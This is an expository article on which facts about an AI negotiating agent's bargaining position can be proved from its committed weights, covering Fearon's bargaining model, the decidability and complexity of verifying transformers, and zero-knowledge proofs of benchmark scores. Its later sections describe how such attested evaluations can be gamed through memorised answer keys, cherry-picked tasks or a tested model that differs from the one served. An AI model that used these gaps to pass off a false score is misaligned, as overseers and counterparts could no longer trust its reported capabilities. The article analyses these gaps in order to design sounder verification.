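# Which Facts About an AI Agent's Bargaining Position Can Be Proved From Its Weights

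## Background: bargaining quantities, network weights and zero-knowledge proofs

When two parties want the same thing and either could fight, sue or leave over it, both usually do better by agreeing on a division, because each would lose something in a fight. They still fail to agree fairly often. One explanation is that each party knows things about its own position that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them. People and companies have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents, and the same difficulty arises there. But an AI agent is partly a file of numbers, its weights, and cryptographers can prove things about a file without showing it, which may make a difference. Whether such proofs can establish the facts that matter in bargaining depends on what those facts are and how far the weights determine them.

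### Why parties fight when a deal exists

The standard model comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both sides know beforehand that war is costly.

Two parties, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1. A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A c_A and costs B c_B, both greater than zero. Each cost is a fraction of what the stake is worth to the party that bears it. If fighting does 10 units of damage to A, then c_A is 0.1 when A values the stake at 100 and 0.5 when A values it at 20. A party with little to gain can therefore have a high c even if the fight would do it little damage.

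Suppose that both parties care only about their average result (economists call this risk neutrality). A fight is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A to A, so A accepts any share x of at least p − c_A. A fight is worth 1 − p − c_B to B, so B accepts a settlement when 1 − x is at least that much, or x ≤ p + c_B. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both would accept, which runs from p − c_A to p + c_B (cut off at 0 and 1, since shares must lie between them). Before any cutting off, its width is c_A + c_B, the amount that a fight would destroy. Both costs are positive, so the range always exists.

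If p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.2, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B, and the other 0.3 is lost to the costs of fighting. A accepts any share of at least 0.5, and B accepts any split that gives A at most 0.8. If they settle with 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, each is 0.15 better off than if they fought.

The result assumes that the parties do not enjoy gambling with the whole stake and that they can divide it. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can add side payments or link one issue to another. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, adds an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. Parties who agree on p can award an indivisible territory by a lottery in which A wins with probability p. Each party then has the same chance of winning as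 in a war but avoids the cost of fighting.

Fights can happen when one side misjudges the other's position. Suppose A wrongly believes that c_B is 0.35. A then estimates B's limit as 0.95 and demands 0.9. B would keep 0.1 by giving in and expects 0.2 from fighting, so B fights, although any division between 0.5 and 0.8 would have been better for both than fighting.

A wrong belief about p can do the same damage. Suppose A correctly estimates its chance of winning at 0.6, but B estimates A's chance at 0.2. B will not let A have more than 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and A will not accept less than 0.5. In general, if A estimates its chance of winning at p_A and B estimates A's chance at p_B, they see a deal only when p_A − p_B is at most c_A + c_B, which is 0.3 here.

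Conflict can happen even without an outright mistake. Suppose A reasonably believes that c_B is 0.2 with probability one quarter and 0.35 with probability three quarters. A can demand 0.8, which B accepts in both cases (assuming an indifferent party accepts), or 0.95, which B accepts only in the second case. The higher demand gives A an average of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.84, so A does better by demanding 0.95 and accepting a one-in-four risk of a fight. Fearon proves a general version of this: for a broad class of beliefs about B's costs, A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's own costs are small enough.

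### What a counterpart wants to know

B would like to know five things about A, and A would like to know the same five about B.

| Quantity | Meaning | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | what the party could do if talks fail | p |
| Costs | what a fight would take from it | the loss that c expresses as a fraction |
| Resolve | how much cost it would bear for the stake, relative to the stake's value to it | c, which shrinks as the party values the stake more |
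| Commitments | actions to which it has bound itself in advance | a limit that overrides the usual calculation |
| Walk-away point | the worst deal it would accept rather than leave without one | p − c_A for A, p + c_B for B |

The walk-away point follows from the other four. If A would suffer a loss of K in a fight and the stake is worth V to A, A's walk-away point is p − K/V. With p = 0.6, K = 10 and V = 100, it is 0.5. If the stake were worth only 50 to A, it would be 0.4.

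A commitment can replace this figure. If A has irrevocably committed to fight rather than accept any share below 0.7, its walk-away point is 0.7 whatever p and c_A are, and the range shrinks to between 0.7 and 0.8. If B has also committed never to leave A more than 0.6, no deal is possible. Clifton discusses the race to commit first that can follow, and compares it to two drivers on a collision course who each throw out the steering wheel.

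A counterpart that learns an agent's walk-away point needs little other information. If B knows that A will take 0.5, B can offer 0.5 and keep the whole surplus. The same holds in trade, where the alternative to a deal is an outside option such as another buyer. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor selling an idea to an investor. Without a deal, the inventor could earn a fraction α of the idea's value. Under the paper's bargaining rule, the inventor receives (1 + α)/2 of the value, so the price is 0.7 when α = 0.4. Both sides know α in this model. If only the inventor knew it, an inventor who convinced the investor that it was 0.6 would receive 0.8.

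A party that seems stronger, or less troubled by costs, gets a better deal, so it has a motive to exaggerate. Parties can also have reasons to hide their strength. Fearon lists the fear that disclosure would make a state militarily vulnerable or spoil a first strike, and the wish not to look like the aggressor.

Because everyone understands these motives, plain announcements are not very credible. Fearon adds to his model a stage at which B may announce how willing it is to fight, where the announcement itself does not affect either side's payoff. If A demanded less after some announcements than after others, every type of B would make the announcement that brings the smallest demand, and A would learn nothing from it. He proves that in any equilibrium in which A does not choose its demand at random, A demands the same as it would have without the announcement, and the risk of war is unchanged.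 On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Costly signals work better, because a weak or uncommitted party would not send them. The classic example is mobilising troops, which can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

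The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is the case closest to the problem of proof. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. On Fearon's reading, the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had too, and it might well have corrected the Russian estimate if it could. But the Russians had no reason to believe a bare statement about the quality of Japanese troops, and a statement detailed enough to convince them would have revealed the plan that the even odds depended on.

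Fearon's second cause of war operates even when neither side hides anything. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. Commitments therefore belong on the list with strength and cost, because a counterpart wants to know what the other side would do now and what it has made itself unable to do later.

More capable negotiators will not necessarily avoid these problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the research field, treats understanding another agent's incentives and capabilities as a basic skill of cooperation. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces bargaining failures to the incentive to keep information private, which greater general ability does not remove. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain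 for a user, already includes counterparties that probe for the user's private limit. The benchmark describes this design as harsher than current practice because today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they know.

### Weights and agents

A neural network consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are a large collection of numbers used in those operations. Training sets the weights, and after that the architecture and weights determine the network's output on every input. In a large language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. A program outside the network picks a fragment according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

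An agent consists of a network's weights together with the prompt, tools, memory, computing budget and surrounding code with which they run. The prompt, tools and code are called the harness. Stephenson and colleagues describe a bargaining agent as a function of the private input of the party it represents, the messages it receives from others, and a random element. Someone who has only the weights knows part of how that function works and none of its inputs.

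In the bargaining experiments of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), language-model agents haggle over a single item, and each agent's prompt states its own cost or value. A competent seller may accept 50 if its prompt gives a cost of 40, but refuses 50 if the cost is 70. The network's weights are identical in both cases, so neither cost can be read from them. Capability looks more promising because training puts a network's skills into its weights, although how much of that skill appears on a given task also depends on the harness. Some of the quantities in the table may lie wholly outside the agent, as when a seller's outside option is an offer from a rival buyer.

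### Proving a fact without showing the weights

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without disclosing it. The owner of a network feeds the weights, together with a long random number, into a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. The owner publishes this string as a fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint, so the owner cannot later swap in different weights unnoticed. The random number keeps outsiders from testing guesses about the weights against the fingerprint. Weights bound in this way are called committed weights. Unlike a commitment in bargaining, which binds a party's conduct, a cryptographic commitment binds only data, so publishing the fingerprint makes no promise about how the network will act.

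A zero-knowledge proof lets one person, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a well-known example, the prover has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind verifier. The verifier puts the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover who can see the difference always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing guesses right half the time. The chance of a bluffer guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so after twenty correct answers the verifier is convinced that the balls differ, but still does not know which one is red. For statements about computer programs, the prover's software translates the computation into a long list of equations and proves, by related but much more elaborate means, that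 the prover knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Modern systems compress the whole exchange into one short message that anyone can check.

Put together, the two tools give statements of this form:

*I know weights W and a random number r such that the fingerprint of W and r is the published string h, and statement S is true of W.*

The verifier sees h, S and the proof. S might be that the network solves at least 400 of 500 public test problems when run in a stated way. The verifier then learns that the score is at least 400, but not the exact score or the weights. In the Japanese case, a government with such a tool could have proved that its chances were at least even without revealing its plan. Clifton suggests a use of this kind for an AI system that has adopted a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the system or its owner really values. The system could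 prove to a threatener that it has the goal without revealing how it would respond to a threat.

There are other ways to make private facts credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced AI systems could copy themselves and let counterparts inspect the copies. But a counterpart that inspects a full copy sees everything, including the walk-away point. Stephenson and colleagues put both parties' agents inside trusted hardware, a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from its owner. The hardware releases the agreed result, or deletes the session if there is none. This depends on the hardware staying secure, and they guard against break-ins by splitting the secret among several machines. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead, and it lets the prover choose a single statement to reveal.

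The difficulty lies in choosing the statement S. The proof hides W but reveals S, and a counterpart who learns that A's walk-away point is at least 0.5 can use that information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, studies agents that can make disclosure conditional, a strategic choice that cryptography does not settle. The fingerprint fixes which weights S concerns, but it does not show that the agent doing the bargaining runs on them. Clifton gives the example of two robots that read each other's source code before each presses a button, where neither can be sure that the other's code controls the other robot's hand. S must also be provable, and the weights must determine whether it is true. One successful run may be enough to show that a network can do something, but showing that it never will requires a proof that covers every input it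 could receive.

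## What it means for a fact to be a predicate of the weights

A predicate of the weights is a statement that is true or false given the weights and public constants, such as "the network has 7 billion weights." If the seller's cost appears only in the prompt, "the seller's cost is 40" is not a predicate of the weights, but the seller can fix this by publishing the prompt as a public constant. The statement "with this prompt, the network refuses an offer of 35" is then either true or false.

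The public constants must also specify how the network runs. If the program picks each next token (a fragment of text, often a word or part of one) at random, one input can lead to many texts. The statement can require the program to take the most probable token every time, or it can treat the random numbers as part of the input. The order of additions also matters, because computers round. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, while subtracting 10^16 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), a theoretical study of transformers (the architecture behind most language models), attaches this caveat to its results, which hold for a fixed order of evaluation. With all such choices fixed, f_W(x) denotes the output of the network with weights W on input x.

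### Four questions to ask of a claim

Someone who hopes to prove a fact about an agent from its weights has four questions to answer.

1. Can anyone state the fact exactly in terms of the weights?
2. Is it decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer?
3. Does it have a certificate, extra information with which a verifier can check the claim in reasonable time?
4. Does the formal statement capture what the counterpart cares about?

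Claims such as "scores 80% on this list", "can write a working exploit" and "is determined" can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

Suppose the list holds 500 problems with an answer key. Let f_W(x) be the network's answer to problem x, and let J(x, y) be 1 if y is the right answer to x and 0 otherwise. The claim is that the sum of J(x, f_W(x)) over the 500 problems is at least 400. Running the network on each problem decides whether the claim is true, and a record of those runs is a certificate. But the counterpart wants to know p, the chance that this party would win a fight, and a test score is only indirect evidence about p. For example, a network that had memorised the answer key would also satisfy the formula.

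An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend. For this claim, J can be a test that runs the network's output against a fixed copy of the program on an isolated machine and returns 1 if the output reads a secret file within ten minutes. The claim becomes that some input x in a set X gives J(x, f_W(x)) = 1. If X contains every possible text, it contains a prompt that spells out an exploit with an instruction to copy it, and almost any model passes. Treating the random numbers as part of the input makes this worse, because a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so some sequence of draws produces any given text. A more useful statement restricts X to prompts that contain only the program's source code and a standard instruction, and requires success in a stated share of random draws. This statement is exact,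 and a good prompt together with its runs would certify it. The counterpart will still want to know how closely the test copy resembles its own systems.

Most of the difficulty in this example was in defining J and X, which comes before any proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They describe a filter that checks each output of a model with a judge function like J and replaces any output that fails with a harmless one. The filtered system satisfies J by construction, but they write that the main practical difficulty is defining J.

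"The agent is determined" does not qualify as a predicate of the weights, because resolve depends on what the stake is worth to the party, and no entry in a file of weights is labeled with that value. One can define a substitute, such as "refuses every offer below 0.5 in these 200 scripted negotiations", and check it by running all 200. But the substitute is easy to check because its author chose it for that reason, and the counterpart learns only how the agent behaves in those 200 scripts.

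### Four logical shapes

Claims about what a network does take four basic forms. In the formulas, x₀ is a particular input, X is a set of inputs, D is a probability distribution over inputs, and θ is a threshold.

| Shape | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One run | J(x₀, f_W(x₀)) = 1 | Given this source code, the network writes an exploit that works |
| Existential | ∃x ∈ X: J(x, f_W(x)) = 1 | Some permitted prompt makes the network write an exploit that works |
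| Universal | ∀x ∈ X: J(x, f_W(x)) = 1 | Whatever the buyer writes, the network does not accept a price below 50 |
| Average | Pr[J(x, f_W(x)) = 1] ≥ θ, with x drawn from D | The network solves at least 80% of problems of this kind |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A score on a list is an average claim in which D gives each of the 500 problems the same probability, and the list is short enough to compute the score exactly. When D covers too many inputs to test them all, one has to sample. With 1,000 inputs drawn independently, the observed success rate lies within 5 percentage points of the true rate more than 98% of the time. This statistical evidence is good enough for many purposes, but it can miss rare events. A seller's network that accepts a ruinous price on one message in a billion will almost certainly pass a test on 1,000 random messages, but a buyer who discovers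 that message can send it every time.

Denying an existential claim produces a universal one. "The network cannot write an exploit" means that no x in X gives J(x, f_W(x)) = 1, so J(x, f_W(x)) = 0 for every x in X. Likewise, denying the universal claim that the seller never accepts less than 50 means that some message gets the seller to accept less than 50.

One successful run proves that an agent can do something, but a failed run rules out only the input tested. If there are a million possible inputs, proving that the agent cannot do it takes either a million runs or an argument that covers many inputs at once. In bargaining, a party that wants a larger share would like to prove that it can do things, while one that wants to reassure its counterpart needs to prove that it cannot do something, such as break into the counterpart's systems. A walk-away point is also a claim about every input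 if it means a limit that the agent will not cross whatever the other side writes.

### Whether an algorithm can settle the question at all

A well-known theorem seems to rule out proving facts about an agent from its weights. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines.

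The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose an algorithm E could tell whether any given program ever prints a working exploit. For any program M and input i, one can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs M on i without printing anything, and, if M stops, prints an exploit already known to work. Q prints an exploit exactly when M stops on i, so applying E to Q would determine whether M stops on i. This would work for every M and i, which contradicts Turing's result, so E cannot exist. A similar construction works for other properties.

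Melo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to AI models and conclude that no program can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs always satisfy a judge function. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, the theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict for every program, but some procedure may still give the right verdict for a particular program. For example, it is easy to show that a program that prints "hello" and stops never prints an exploit. Because no general method can check an arbitrary finished model, Melo and colleagues recommend building models from parts with proven properties.

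The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory, whereas a neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size and then stops. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and Melo and colleagues note that one could in principle run the network on all of them and apply the judge J each time. A 10-bit input takes 1,024 runs. This enumeration decides every property of a network's outputs, including universal and average claims, as long as J always returns an answer.

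For a language model, the number of runs is far too large to carry out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 inputs of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4699, and current models accept much longer inputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, suggests 2^80 (about 10^24) as the sort of number that still counts as tractable. So these facts are decidable, but that is almost no help in practice.

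An agent can lose even this guarantee. The 2024 version points out that a network that always stops may become part of a system that never does, once a program feeds its outputs back to it in a loop. On its own, a deterministic model that reads texts of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion weights, to an external dictionary of names and values. In each cycle, a short program fetched a prompt from this memory, ran the model on it, and stored the values the output assigned. The prompts made the system imitate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, which can carry out any computation given the right starting tape. For the imitation to be exact, the model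 only had to answer 29 different prompts correctly. It answered all 29 correctly with random choice switched off and its weights unchanged.

The setup was brittle, since other language models failed at it and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". But 29 claims, each about a single run, were enough to show that no algorithm can decide, for every starting content of the memory, whether this agent ever stops. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reached a similar result without the external memory, by letting the model write unlimited intermediate text. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved that transformers with standard attention, the operation by which each position in a text draws information from others, can in general carry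 out any computation if they may write intermediate text and use a suitable encoding of relative position.

If an agent of this kind will eventually write an exploit, running it for long enough will show that, but if it never will, the run may go on forever without settling the question.

No real agent has unlimited memory. An agent with a fixed disk and a limit of 10,000 steps is again a finite object, and the 2024 version proposes a step counter for this purpose. A provable claim about an agent therefore has to list the budget among its public constants, and the counterpart learns nothing from it about the agent's behavior after step 10,000.

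In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to the appeal to finiteness. Checking one fixed finite system is decidable, though it can be intractable, but a guarantee that covers every finite system is undecidable, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The preprint argues that a general AI that can rewrite itself needs the broader guarantee, because its next version might be any finite system. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only if nothing limits what the system may turn into, which seems a strong assumption for an agent that a company rents out to negotiate supply contracts. The objection does not apply to a proof about committed weights, which concerns a single file, but it does affect how long that proof stays useful. If the agent retrains itself between two rounds of talks, the fingerprint changes and the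 old proof no longer covers the network in use.

### How hard it is to find out whether some input works

Since enumeration is infeasible, the next question is whether a better method could work in general. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the simplest existential question about a transformer, whether it accepts any input at all. They worked with encoders, transformers that read a whole text and return a verdict on it, unlike language models, which generate more text. An encoder accepts a text if its output is 1.

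Suppose someone wants to verify that an encoder accepts only texts in which a permitted value follows each keyword. This universal claim is false exactly when the encoder accepts some text in which a keyword is not followed by a permitted value, so checking the claim means searching for such a text. Many other checks reduce to a search in the same way.

Sälzer and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on what one assumes about input length and arithmetic.

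| Assumption | Difficulty of deciding whether the encoder accepts any input |
|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Inputs of any length, precision that grows slowly with length | Undecidable |
| Inputs of at most n tokens, with n written in unary | NP-complete |
| Inputs of at most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Inputs of any length, fixed-width arithmetic | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

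The undecidability proof uses a tiling puzzle. Given a finite set of tile types and rules about which types may lie next to each other, the task is to fill a triangle in which each row is one tile longer than the row before. The triangle may be any size, but its first and last tiles must be of given types. No algorithm can determine, for every set of tiles, whether this is possible. For any such set, Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that reads a text as a list of tiles and accepts it exactly when it describes a correct tiling. Two layers work out the row and column of each tile, another checks each tile against its neighbours, and the last gathers the results. An algorithm that could always tell whether a transformer accepts at least one text could therefore also tell whether any set of tiles has a correct tiling, so no such algorithm can exist.

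Limiting the length makes the problem decidable, which leaves the third question, about certificates. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Here the certificate is the accepted input, which the verifier checks by running the transformer. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A fast general method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

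How the bound is written matters because complexity theory measures time against the length of the description. In binary, the number 1,000 takes ten digits, so an input of 1,000 tokens is far longer than the description of its limit. The problem's complexity then rises to NEXPTIME, where certificates may be exponentially long. Unary avoids this by writing 1,000 as a thousand strokes, which makes the description as long as the input it allows. The unary version describes bargaining better, since someone has to run the network on the text and pay for each token.

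If a transformer uses fixed-width arithmetic, as real hardware does, whether it accepts at least one text is decidable even with no limit on the text's length. Sälzer and colleagues show that if such a transformer encodes positions in a repeating pattern and accepts some text, it also accepts one of at most exponential length, because cutting certain passages from a longer text doesn't change the verdict. With arbitrary position encodings, the problem is still decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. Problems that hard provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-hard problems this is only conjectured.

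Bergsträßer and colleagues obtained a stronger result for a simpler kind of transformer, in which each position draws information from exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts anything is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. This remains true at fixed precision and when positions draw only on earlier ones, roughly as they do in a language model. The proof uses transformers whose size grows polynomially with a number n, while the shortest text they accept has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, or about 10^308 for n = 10. An existential claim can therefore be true even though every example that proves it is too long to write down, which is another reason to include a length limit in X.

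The hardness proofs of Sälzer and colleagues rely on hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, whereas most models in use have softmax attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) partly closes this gap by proving that the question is undecidable even for softmax transformers with two layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can test whether the counts of different tokens in a text satisfy a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. But the test needs precision that grows with the length of the text, which a fixed-width chip does not provide.

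These are all worst-case results. They show that no efficient method handles every transformer in a class, but not that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The hard cases in the proofs are networks designed to check tilings or run giant counters. Whether training tends to produce networks that are similarly hard to analyse is an open question, and Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

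### Proving that no input works

Proving that no message makes a seller's network accept less than 50 is the negation of the search problem. For inputs of at most n tokens, with n in unary, deciding whether no input makes a given encoder accept is coNP-complete, because deciding whether some input does is NP-complete. Problems in coNP have short, quickly checkable certificates for their "no" answers. Here the certificate is an input that the encoder accepts, but if no such input exists, there may be no short proof of that.

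If every true claim of this form had a short certificate, the problem would be in NP. Every problem in coNP translates into it, so NP and coNP would be equal. Few complexity theorists believe they are, though nobody has disproved it. Equality would mean, for instance, that every unsolvable puzzle of the Sudoku type, however large, has a short proof that it is unsolvable, just as the filled grid is a short proof that a puzzle is solvable.

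So a seller should not expect a general method that yields a short proof for every network that never accepts less than 50, though a short proof may still exist for a given network. For example, if the last layer of an encoder multiplies everything by zero, the encoder rejects every input, and inspecting that layer is enough to prove it. Trained networks are harder to analyze, but some methods succeed on particular ones.

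The argument about NP and coNP concerns a certificate that the prover hands over and the verifier reads. A verifier who can ask questions and make random choices, like the colour-blind person with the two balls, is in a better position. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of statements that a prover with unlimited computing power can prove through conversation to a verifier who works in polynomial time, with a negligible chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains coNP, so there is a conversation that would convince a buyer that no message of up to n tokens makes the seller's network give in.

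In the conversation, the claim that the network rejects every input becomes a claim about a sum. The input is L bits, and a polynomial g(b₁, …, b_L) equals 1 when the network accepts the input and 0 when it rejects it. A real construction adds variables for the intermediate steps of the computation to keep g manageable. The sum of g over all 2^L inputs is the number of inputs the network accepts, so the claim is that this sum is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2^L.

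The prover first sends a one-variable polynomial s₁(t), which is meant to be the sum of g over all the bits except the first, with t in place of b₁. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 0, picks a random number r₁, and asks the prover to justify the value s₁(r₁). That value is a sum over only L − 1 bits, so the same step applies again. After L rounds no sum remains, and the verifier computes g(r₁, …, r_L) once and compares it with the last value the prover claimed. If the true total is not 0, the prover must send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. That polynomial agrees with the right one at only a few points, so a random r₁ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false value to justify. The same happens in each later round, so the final comparison almost certainly fails.

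The verifier does little work, but the prover has to compute sums with about 2^L terms, which is again about 10^4699 for a 1,000-token input. A better protocol would not remove the problem in general, because if the prover could always answer quickly, prover and verifier together would amount to a fast algorithm for a coNP-complete problem. Zero-knowledge techniques can hide the weights and shorten the exchange, but the prover still has to do the computation. A seller who wants to prove in zero knowledge that its network never accepts less than 50 must first find a proof of this that is short enough to write down.

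## Proving that a model can do something

One successful run is enough to prove that a network can do something, and anyone who has the weights can check it by repeating the run. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret can instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. Such a proof establishes a capability lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much.

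### From committed weights to a published score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for a whole test. A company that keeps its weights private can publish a false benchmark score, or sell access to a cheaper model than the one it tested. The paper's four-step method addresses both problems with zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that consist of one short message.

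1. **Commit.** The owner translates the network into a circuit, a list of equations that hold only if someone has done the network's arithmetic correctly. The circuit also computes a hash of the weights, so every later proof carries the same fingerprint h.
2. **Prove each inference.** The owner runs the network on the test inputs in the ordinary way and records the results. For each input x and output y, the owner then proves that secret weights with fingerprint h turn x into y. This can happen hours after the run. A language model needs a proof for every token it generates, although several machines can work on different tokens at once.
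3. **Aggregate.** In the simplest version, the owner publishes all the proofs, and anyone can check them and work out the score. This exposes every output, and a rival could train a copy of the model on them. The owner can instead build a further circuit that checks the proofs, compares the outputs with the answer key and reveals only the score.
4. **Publish.** The attestation consists of the score, the proof and h. A customer who later doubts where an answer came from can demand a proof that weights with fingerprint h produce that answer.

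A counterpart in a negotiation could demand the same proof. As South and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that the owner has weights that can produce the answer, but not that the owner used them at the time. The method also relies on public parameters, and someone has to generate these from secret random numbers and then destroy the numbers. South and colleagues take the parameters from a ceremony with many contributors, which is safe if at least one of them was honest.

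The tests used small models: a linear regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, and two classifiers for handwritten digits. They also included the half of an image generator that draws faces (about 1.1 million weights), an LSTM (an older type of network for sequences) with 29,000 weights, and a 250,000-weight version of nanoGPT, a small imitation of the language model GPT-2. The nanoGPT test used a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

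Later systems handle much larger networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applied its framework to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with public weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to attesting a score, because it proves that committed weights reach a claimed value of a stated objective on public evaluation texts. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for commercial services that keep their weights hidden, and it fixes the weights at publication, before any proof begins. *Sable* (2026) suits only models with public weights. Its proofs reveal parts of the computation, so a provider who used it for a secret model would end up publishing the model. Proving is still slow. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds for one inference of their nanoGPT, and *DiFR* (2025) gives about 2,646 seconds per token for *ZKTorch* (2025) on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion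 weights.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a network's layers. The method was run on a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights, though only once. This kind of sampling gives weak assurance about a single answer. If the verifier checks 8 of 80 layers, a prover who cheated in one layer goes undetected nine times out of ten. The assurance is stronger for a score based on many answers. A prover who wants to add 50 false successes has to cheat at least 50 times, and if the verifier draws a fresh sample of layers each time, the chance of passing every check is at most 0.9^50, or about half a percent.

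### The statement and its gaps

The statement proved has the form given in the background section, with a score in place of S:

*I know weights W and a random number r such that the fingerprint of W and r is h, and J(x₁, f_W(x₁)) + … + J(x_N, f_W(x_N)) ≥ k.*

The tasks x₁ to x_N, the judge J with its answer key, the threshold k, the architecture and the harness are all public. f_W is the network as the circuit computes it, usually with rounded numbers, because proving exact floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation. If the owner uses the unrounded network, its score will probably be close to the proved one, but the proof does not cover it.

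The statement covers only N particular tasks, so a model that has memorised the answers still satisfies it. South and colleagues point out that a provider could train a poor model to score well on a benchmark, prove its score honestly and serve that same model to customers, and every check would pass.

The owner may also have picked the tasks. If a network solves one task in ten, its owner can run it on 5,000 tasks, keep the 500 or so that it solved, and publish a valid proof of a perfect score on them.

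Even a list that nobody has tampered with is only a sample. The counterpart can use a score of 400 out of 500 to estimate how often the network solves tasks of this kind only if someone drew the 500 at random from such tasks.

South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could hold a private test set and publish only its hash, which would keep the tasks out of the training data. But a counterpart who knows nothing about the test can't interpret a score on it, so they would have to trust whoever wrote the test or get further proofs about its contents.

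### Drawing the tasks after the commitment

A better remedy is to fix the weights before drawing the tasks. The two parties agree on a distribution D, for example a program that writes small pieces of software and plants a flaw in each. The owner publishes h and the hash of a secret number a. The counterpart then announces a number b. The owner reveals a, and the program generates 1,000 tasks using a + b as its seed. Neither party can steer the draw, as long as an owner who refuses to reveal a counts as having failed. Computing the seed from h alone would be unsafe because h depends on r, so the owner could try millions of values of r until one led to an easy draw.

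Let θ be the network's true success rate over D and θ̂ the share it solves out of n independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, holds whatever θ is:

Pr[θ̂ − θ ≥ t] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 limits the risk of an overestimate to at most 1% and gives t = √(ln 100 / 2n). With n = 1,000, t is √(4.605 / 2,000), or about 0.048. If the network solves 800 of the 1,000 tasks, then θ̂ = 0.8 and the lower bound is 0.8 − 0.048 = 0.752. If the true rate were 75.2% or less, a result this good would occur at most 1% of the time.

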